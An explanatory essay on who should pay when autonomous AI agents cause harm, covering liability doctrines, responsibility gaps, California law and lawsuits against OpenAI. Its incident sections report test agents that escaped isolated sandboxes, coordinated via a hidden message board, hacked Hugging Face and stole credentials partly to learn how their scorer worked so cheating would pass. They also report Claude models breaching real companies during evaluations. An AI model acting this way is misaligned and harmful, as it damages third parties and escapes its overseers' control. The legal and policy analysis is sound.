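# Who Should Pay When Autonomous AI Causes Harm: Developers, Deployers and the Precedent of Card Fraud

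## AI agents, the people behind them and the law's basic terms

Liability for autonomous AI concerns who must bear the loss when an AI system, acting without a person directing each step, harms someone. The loss can fall on the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the person using it, or the victim, who bears it if the law offers no claim against anyone else. Legislators, courts and scholars disagree about who should pay, partly because some care most about compensating victims and others about getting companies to prevent harm at a sensible cost. Online shopping raised a comparable question a generation earlier. When a thief pays with a stolen card number, the cardholder, the shop or a bank must bear the loss. The rules that card companies and lawmakers wrote for that case are a precedent with a long record.

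### What makes an agent autonomous

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or buying goods, without a person approving each step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes consumer agents as tools that transact, communicate and manage accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on its "action space", meaning the tools and permissions people have given it and the systems it can reach. A mediocre model with the password to a company's bank account is more dangerous than a much more capable one that can access only a calendar.

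AI agents range from those that often pause for approval to those that decide and act alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of today's agents are not fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the degree of autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a developer can make the same model ask permission at every turn or never. This matters for liability because when an agent acts alone, somebody has usually chosen to let it.

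Lawyers sometimes use "autonomous" differently. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales deals with harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reported that the draft statement called a technology autonomous when its output is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its user has limited power to control the result. A chatbot that only writes text can meet that test, though an engineer would hardly call it autonomous. A court can use the engineer's definition to identify who could have stopped an action, while the taskforce's bears more on whether anyone could have foreseen it.

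### The parties in the chain

The developer trains or builds the model, but a business cannot use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. It calls the work of combining them "system integration". The developer may do this work itself, or a separate firm, the integrator, may adapt somebody else's model and sell the finished product.

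The deployer, called the "operator" in some laws, puts the system to work and sets its task and permissions. The user gives the system day-to-day instructions and may be the deployer's employee or customer. A third party is someone harmed by the system who has no contract with its developer or deployer. Third parties are in the hardest position in one respect, because they never had the chance to bargain over who would pay.

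These are roles, and one company can hold several of them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to learn what safeguards a model needs, and it ran this one without the level of protection its public products have. It meant the agents to work separately, on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution.

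Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. They reached the internet through flaws in software that OpenAI hosted, and then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. No one at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differ. Hugging Face inferred that they were after the test's solutions, according to its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators with access to the agents' written reasoning, reached a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on behalf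 of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, the agents had found a general way to cheat within hours, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the cheating would pass. OpenAI adds that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in could not have raised their marks.

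Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The scope of the investigation, which OpenAI had agreed with METR, excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security damage, so the evidence about the damage comes from the two companies.

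Hugging Face dated the agents' activity from 9 to 13 July and recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials for several of its services. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection with the test, and some technical records of search queries. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the matter to the police. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first notice that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

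On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found in their investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. According to Willison's (2026) reconstruction in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

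Cameron argues in *The five-day gap* that this interval deserves more attention than the escape. A victim's decisions about whom to notify, what to tell its insurer and whether to call the police all depend on whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face had thousands of logged events but could not tell which it was, and learned the answer because OpenAI found and disclosed it. A victim that cannot identify its attacker also has nobody to sue.

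OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. In a different incident, a newer model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted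 by publication had not noticed the break-ins.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so no dispute can arise over which of the two should pay. It trained the models, set the task, chose which safeguards to leave off and ran the machines. Hugging Face was effectively a third party, because it had OpenAI as a customer but no part in the test. Other firms also contributed to what happened. The agents got out through a flawed program written by a software vendor, and Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses.

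### A retailer and its supplier

In ordinary business, different parties often fill these roles. Suppose a small online retailer rents an agent to handle complaints. A developer trained the model, and an integrator turned it into a customer-service product. The retailer gives the agent access to refunds and customer records, tells it to clear a backlog of disputed orders, and closes for the weekend. One record contains an old email with a login to the order database of a toy-maker that supplies the retailer through a wholesaler. The agent logs in, finds entries that conflict with the refunds it is processing, and wipes the database.

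The supplier spends $40,000 restoring its records and loses $10,000 in orders. It has no contract with the retailer, the integrator or the developer, so it is a third party. Each of the three made a choice that contributed to the loss: the developer trained a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, the integrator let the agent delete records without asking for confirmation, and the retailer left the agent unsupervised with more access than the job needed. The example is invented, but as with the exposed password here, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials they had found exposed on the internet.

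### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the UK taskforce's statement, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and caused it a loss by breaching that duty. The supplier might argue that a careful retailer would not have let the agent run unsupervised all weekend. In a claim over the Hugging Face breach, the claimant would probably start with OpenAI's own admissions. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

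Strict liability is liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. If a statute imposed it on developers, a developer that had tested its agent as thoroughly as possible would still owe the supplier the $50,000.

A product defect is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings that makes it less safe than the law requires. The supplier could argue that a customer-service agent that can erase a database without confirmation is badly designed, or that the retailer should have been warned that the agent would try any password it found.

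Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. If a clerk carelessly wiped the database while sorting out refunds, the retailer would have to pay as the clerk's employer, however well it had chosen and trained the clerk. In the taskforce's view of English law, the retailer would not be vicariously liable if an AI agent did the same. Stevens & Bolton report that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. Mishcon de Reya add that, for the same reason, the system itself cannot be liable.

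Causation is the link between what the defendant did and the loss. Courts commonly ask whether the loss would have happened anyway, and then whether it was too remote or too surprising a result to hold the defendant responsible. Autonomy complicates the question of surprise most. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The phrase "of that kind" matters a great deal because, although nobody could have predicted that the agent would wipe this supplier's database on this Saturday, it is easier to foresee that an unsupervised agent might misuse a login.

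Damages are the money a court orders the defendant to pay. They are meant to put the victim in the position it would have been in without the harm, so the supplier would claim its restoration costs and lost orders. A court might award less if the supplier had carelessly kept no backup.

### Paying, guilt and blame

All of these terms belong to civil law, in which the victim sues for money and normally has to show only that their case is more likely right than wrong. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish. It must prove guilt to a much higher standard and, for most serious offences, also prove a guilty state of mind.

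That last requirement is hard to apply when an agent carried out the act. Schneier asked why the American authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab, whose author's conviction was upheld in 1991. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside. They also note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Their theory has a gap, because the provision they rely on covers a person who recklessly causes damage after *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff intended a test on their own systems. English law has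 the same problem. Cameron points out that its computer-crime statute requires a person who meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

The American statute also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of its terms, so the same question about intent arises in civil cases. A negligence claim avoids that question because carelessness is enough.

Moral blame can differ from legal liability. Under strict liability, a developer might owe money without having done anything wrong, while an engineer who ignored a warning may deserve blame that no court will express. This distinction matters when reading companies' statements of regret. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but said in the same passage that many factors had contributed. It was describing its approach to the repairs, not conceding a legal claim.

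An AI agent has no money and no standing in court, so an order to pay the supplier's $50,000 has to name a person or a company. Some people will still want to blame the agents. OpenAI published extracts in which one agent's reasoning described the access as "arguably unauthorized" and others declined to take part, which looks a little like conscience in some of them but not all.

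## Whether an AI's autonomy can leave no one responsible

Some philosophers have argued that an autonomous machine can do harm for which it is unfair to hold any person responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. If they are right, a developer or deployer that a court orders to pay for such harm is paying for something that was not its fault.

### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the gap its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, Matthias wrote, the maker or operator answers for what it does because they determine how it behaves. A machine that learns can change the rules it acts on after it has left the factory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

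1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules it has picked up from data or experience. Its makers did not write those rules, so they neither control nor foresee what it does in a particular case.
3. Its users did not build it, and once they have given it a goal they do not choose the steps.
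4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias did not think society would give up these machines, so he expected it to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar view of autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by ruling out the candidates for blame one by one. He imagined an AI-flown aircraft that picks its own targets and bombs a column of soldiers who have plainly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less the programmers determine its choices. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft out did not pick the target, and nobody can punish the aircraft,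 because it cannot suffer. Sparrow's practical conclusion was stricter than Matthias's. He argued that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

### Choosing to run an unpredictable system

The usual reply is that somebody chose to release a system they could not predict. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of the crash, but most people still blame the driver for getting into the car. Philosophers call this "tracing", because it follows responsibility back to a point when the person had control. OpenAI could not have known in June that its agents would attack Hugging Face in July. But it knew that it was setting capable hacking agents to work with safeguards off, on tasks that some of them might never solve, and it could have decided not to.

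Tracing responsibility to a person's earlier choice works only if that person could have known about the risk at the time. If a developer tests an agent thoroughly for a year and finds nothing wrong, and the agent then does damage of a kind nobody had imagined, there is no careless choice to trace the harm to. Even when there is one, the blame can be too small for the harm. An integrator who left out a confirmation step made a modest mistake, and in a large company dozens of people may each have made a smaller one.

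These leftover cases may not be a scandal, since lightning and disease also hurt people without anyone deserving blame. They feel different because an AI agent breaks rules while pursuing a goal, so the harm looks like wrongdoing. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will still want to punish someone for what robots do, even when no one deserves it.

The argument is weakest when applied to payment rather than blame. Matthias held that makers who cannot predict a machine can be neither morally responsible *nor liable* for what it does, but his premises support only the first claim. The law often makes people pay without blaming them. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, has to pay if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. One can accept all of Matthias's premises and still think that a developer should pay, because it profits from the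 agent and can insure against the loss. Someone also has to bear the loss even if nobody is to blame. The toy-maker whose database the retailer's agent wiped is still $50,000 short, and if lack of control is a reason to spare the developer, the toy-maker has a stronger claim to be spared because it had less control over the agent than anyone.

The gap does cause trouble wherever the law makes liability depend on somebody's state of mind.

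### The intent requirement in hacking law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the clearest case. Cohen and colleagues list its main offences as intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, doing so with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code in order to cause damage. In OpenAI's case, no human meant the agents to break in.

Cohen and colleagues think two older cases would help a prosecutor or a claimant. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia found that a claimant had adequately alleged intent against Porsche, whose remote software update entered a vehicle's system and caused damage the company had not intended. The other case concerned the Morris worm, which spread without further direction from its author. Both cases suggest that a defendant can be liable without intending the *damage*. But Porsche meant to send its update into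 the cars, and Morris meant to release a program that would enter other people's computers. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack test machines, so these precedents do not obviously make up for the missing intent.

In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

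Requiring intent also favours companies that know little about what their agents are likely to do, because it is harder to show that anyone there intended what the agents did. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments before removing safeguards, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. That is sensible advice, but the same records could show that the company foresaw the danger.

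Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill to close the intent gap. To do that, a statute has to change what prosecutors or claimants must prove about the access itself. It could treat an agent's access as the access of the company running it, or it could cover people who recklessly let an agent break in. Under either rule, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could lead to liability even if no human wanted it. But the federal act is also a criminal statute, and security researchers run hostile software in laboratories every day. Imprisoning them for an escape they did not intend needs more justification than making their employer pay for the repairs.

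### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes this rule, AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. If the toy-maker sued in California, the rule would cover the developer, the integrator and the retailer.

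The defence that AB 316 forbids is close to using the responsibility gap as an argument in court. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because someone else's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. Without AB 316, a company might try to argue that its AI agent's action was such an act.

AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted by itself but leaves all other defences in place. A defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The retailer therefore cannot blame the agent, but it can blame the integrator for leaving out the confirmation step, and all three companies can argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss. Courts will have to distinguish the claim that the AI acted by itself from the claim that its makers could not foresee the result, since a defendant could describe the same behaviour either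 way.

AB 316 does not create a new claim. The plaintiff still has to prove whatever the underlying law requires, including any required state of mind.

### LASST's suit against OpenAI

This limit matters in the lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

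LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The statute covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer *or causes it to be accessed*. The second phrase suits agents well, because a company can cause access even if no one who works there accesses the computer directly. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST adds that OpenAI built and deployed the agents, and cites AB 316 to rule out the defense that the agents acted alone.

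But the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant acted "knowingly". AB 316 probably does not help with this, because a lack of knowledge is more than a defence. To meet the requirement, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it.

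The complaint's chronology gives this some support. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the agents had reached the internet through an internal software tool by 26 May and had taken administrator control of that tool by 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, two days before Hugging Face's records of the attack begin. If the people who restarted the tests knew why the tool had been offline, they had good reason to expect another escape. That would be strong evidence of carelessness, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to *knowingly* causing access to the computers of a company nobody had in mind.

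LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. The agents did not break into its computers, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to sue over unlawful business practices that have caused them a loss. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling supports this argument. In a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, the court held that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent staff time countering a practice that threatened its existing mission.

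The Unfair Competition Law does not offer private plaintiffs damages, and LASST asks for none. It seeks its legal fees and an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. If OpenAI did not know that its agents were entering Hugging Face, an order against knowing access might not have covered the intrusion that prompted the suit. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unlawful or unfair business practices, which could apply to the way OpenAI runs its tests.

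LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. As the owner of the computers, Hugging Face could seek compensation in its own name under the state hacking statute. OpenAI called the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI. His office served the company with a subpoena on the day LASST filed its complaint (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November.

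The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Neither law by itself requires proof that somebody intended to enter a computer. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This allegation makes the same argument as the philosophers' reply about choosing to run an unpredictable system. It also addresses foreseeability, which defendants can still contest under AB 316.

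The state's best evidence on that point may be OpenAI's alleged admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not establish how serious most of those episodes were, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details. Even so, it matters how many of them happened before July, because a company will find it hard to call a loss of control unforeseeable if it had already happened many times.

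Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control while its staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. That claim depends on what the company said, so it would stand even if no one could have predicted the attack.

California Attorney General Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. His complaint also seeks civil penalties. Public nuisance claims can be expensive for an industry. Paint manufacturers paid $305 million in 2019 to settle one that California cities and counties had brought over lead paint in homes. That money went towards dealing with the hazard, and Hugging Face would likewise not receive damages if Bonta won.

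OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other labs having the same problem may make the choice of defendant look unfair, but it also makes the problem look more foreseeable.

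Both cases are at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. In a wider suit, the nonprofit Irreplaceable Education Fund and three others seek an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Whitmer among the lawyers.

### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described the danger that the wrong person, rather than no one, will be held responsible when an automated system fails. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, because the operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which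 crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing situation with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault for looking at a phone, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and had cut the crew from two people to one.

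With AI agents, the person most likely to be in this position is an employee whose job is to approve the agent's actions. Someone who clicks "allow" several hundred times a day will eventually allow something disastrous, and the log will record that a human approved it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign blame when they cannot assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The jurors first divided fault, in percentages, among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

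In the first round, 36% of the jurors put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they did not reliably put it on the deployer. Some of it went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated this "leakage".

Assigning fault to the agent can reduce how much of its $50,000 loss the toy-maker recovers. Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the agent, 40% to the retailer and 20% to the toy-maker for keeping no backup. If the agent's share passes to the retailer, which deployed the agent, the toy-maker recovers 80%, or $40,000. If the juror splits that share equally between the two companies, the toy-maker recovers 60%, or $30,000. In the few American states where any fault by the victim defeats a claim, it recovers nothing either way.

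The range from 27% to 73% is too wide to show how common leakage is, and the participants only read a paragraph online, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue over it. The researchers also wrote the cases so that the fault would be finely balanced. A victim like Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, might get less of the blame. And because the researchers treated the deployer and the developer as one party, the study cannot show how jurors would choose between them.

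In a final round, the researchers explained to jurors rules under which a small change in someone's percentage of the blame could eliminate the victim's compensation or make one defendant owe nearly all of it, and a live calculator showed the consequences. Jurors rarely moved anyone across such a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for making careless deployers and users of generative AI "jointly and severally" liable, which means the victim could collect the whole award from either of them. That would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, because the deployer would have to cover the user's share. It would help less when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the victim's share would still be deducted from the award.

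## The case for making the deployer answer

The mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI did not agree on who should take on its share of the fault. Schneier, a security technologist, argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that it should always be the deployer, just as an employer answers for its staff. He says that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them as such. If a company hires people to write summaries, it is liable for their mistakes, and if a human agent signs a contract in its name, it has to honour the contract. Schneier argues that letting companies off when they use AI for the same work would be "a massive handout" and would encourage them to replace people with AI, which is already cheaper and would then also free them from liability for errors.

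The victims of a clerk's mistake could collect from the clerk's employer, and on this view the victims of an AI agent's mistake should be able to collect from the business that deployed it. The argument does not require agents to be more dangerous than people, so it would apply even to an agent that made half as many mistakes as the clerks it replaced.

### How vicarious liability works

An employer is vicariously liable if its employee commits a legal wrong that is closely enough connected with the job.

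American courts decide who counts as an employee largely based on control. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that an employer needs only the right to control how the work is done, even if it rarely uses that right. The retailer in the earlier example has something like this right over its refund agent, because it writes the instructions and can switch the agent off. Companies are not usually liable for independent contractors, such as a plumber who decides how to fix the pipes, as they are for employees. An agent that plans its own steps is a little like the plumber, so a court that took the comparison literally might hold deployers less responsible for more autonomous agents.

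The connection with the job is called the scope of employment. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist while making deliveries is within it, but one who takes the van out to settle a private quarrel probably is not. For AI agents, the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions that the company gave. The retailer never authorised its agent to use the toy-maker's login, but employers often have to pay for staff who break rules while trying to do their jobs, and the agent wiped the database to clear its backlog. An agent has no personal business to pursue, so almost everything it does is connected with some task. This limit would therefore protect deployers less than it protects employers, unless courts made an exception for agents that an outsider had hijacked.

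The comparison is weakest on the question of legal wrongdoing. An AI agent is not a legal person, as the UK taskforce noted, so in law it has committed no wrong for which the retailer could be liable. An employer can still be liable for an employee's use of AI at work, as the Solicitors Journal reports. If the retailer's manager carelessly left the agent running all weekend, the retailer is liable for that carelessness. But the toy-maker has no such claim if everyone at the retailer took reasonable care. Schneier's rule would give it a claim even then, which would change the law in many countries.

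One change would be to ask whether a human employee would have been at fault for doing the same thing. The retailer's case is fairly easy, since a reasonable clerk does not log in to another company's database and delete it.

The blog post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes treating the deployer as if it had done whatever the AI did, in criminal as well as civil cases. Where an offence requires intent, a court would look for the intent in the AI. Under this rule, OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal instead asked what the programmer had known when writing the program. That test works for software that follows fixed instructions, but nobody at the retailer or its suppliers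 wrote an instruction to use the toy-maker's password.

### Animals and their keepers

An animal cannot commit a legal wrong either, but its keeper often has to pay for the harm it does. In common-law countries, according to the Solicitors Journal, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if the keeper was at fault or knew that the animal was dangerous. The keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable because they brought an unpredictable risk into the community. The journal suggests that a predictable, low-risk AI tool might be treated like a domesticated animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions like a wild one. A deployer could then reduce its liability by giving its agents less access.

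The dog analogy also gives a good reason to keep the rule to civil cases. One commenter on the blog post agreed that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but thought it "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another objected that an AI is a machine, not an animal. The post's author replied that a tractor sent to plant seeds, unlike an AI, would not break into the neighbour's shed to steal some.

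A more serious difference is that a breeder gives up control of a dog when selling it, whereas a developer can change every copy of a hosted model overnight. A dog's keeper and a model's deployer also ought to know different things, because each dog has its own temperament but thousands of businesses may run the same model. If a copy at another shop has already misused a stray password, the retailer's copy might well do the same, and the developer is far more likely than the retailer to have heard about it.

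### Air Canada and Google

Supporters of deployer liability most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal. The airline's chatbot had misled a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this argument "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission", as quoted in Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. The customer won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

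The tribunal's reasoning is narrower than Schneier's. It treated the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website" and found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care. The case therefore concerns a company's own carelessness and does not depend on comparing the chatbot to an employee. The claimant was also a customer, which the toy-maker was not, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

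On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ruled in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered that there were signs of fraud, and connected the publisher and a related company with disreputable firms they had nothing to do with. None of the pages it linked to made that connection.

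Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the overview contained new statements in its own words and that these were Google's, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly under different laws. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. The Hamm case can also go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but no higher court appears to have ruled in either case by early December.

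Schneier concedes that the ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews, because tests found mistakes in about 10% of them. He thinks it would be good if Google had to make serious errors very rare.

But the judgment supports deployer liability in general less strongly than the headlines suggested. The court issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded no damages. German courts can grant such an injunction without finding fault, while a claim for damages normally requires at least negligence. Google was also both developer and deployer. The court held it responsible partly because it controlled the algorithms, whereas the retailer does not control those of the model it rents.

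### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case, Derek Mobley used agency law to sue the software company Workday for discrimination, and did not sue the employers that deployed its screening platform. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

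American discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a discrimination case against Workday continue on that basis. She held that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its tools, and that it made no difference that software did the rejecting.

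Lin shared Schneier's worry that companies could escape liability by handing decisions to AI, but she also saw a problem that deployer liability alone would not solve. In her example, a vendor secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. Employers who unknowingly use the tool would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be unless the vendor was.

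In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed for applicants nationwide. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, holding that Workday is "directly liable" for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal mid-case on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

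### What the retailer could have done

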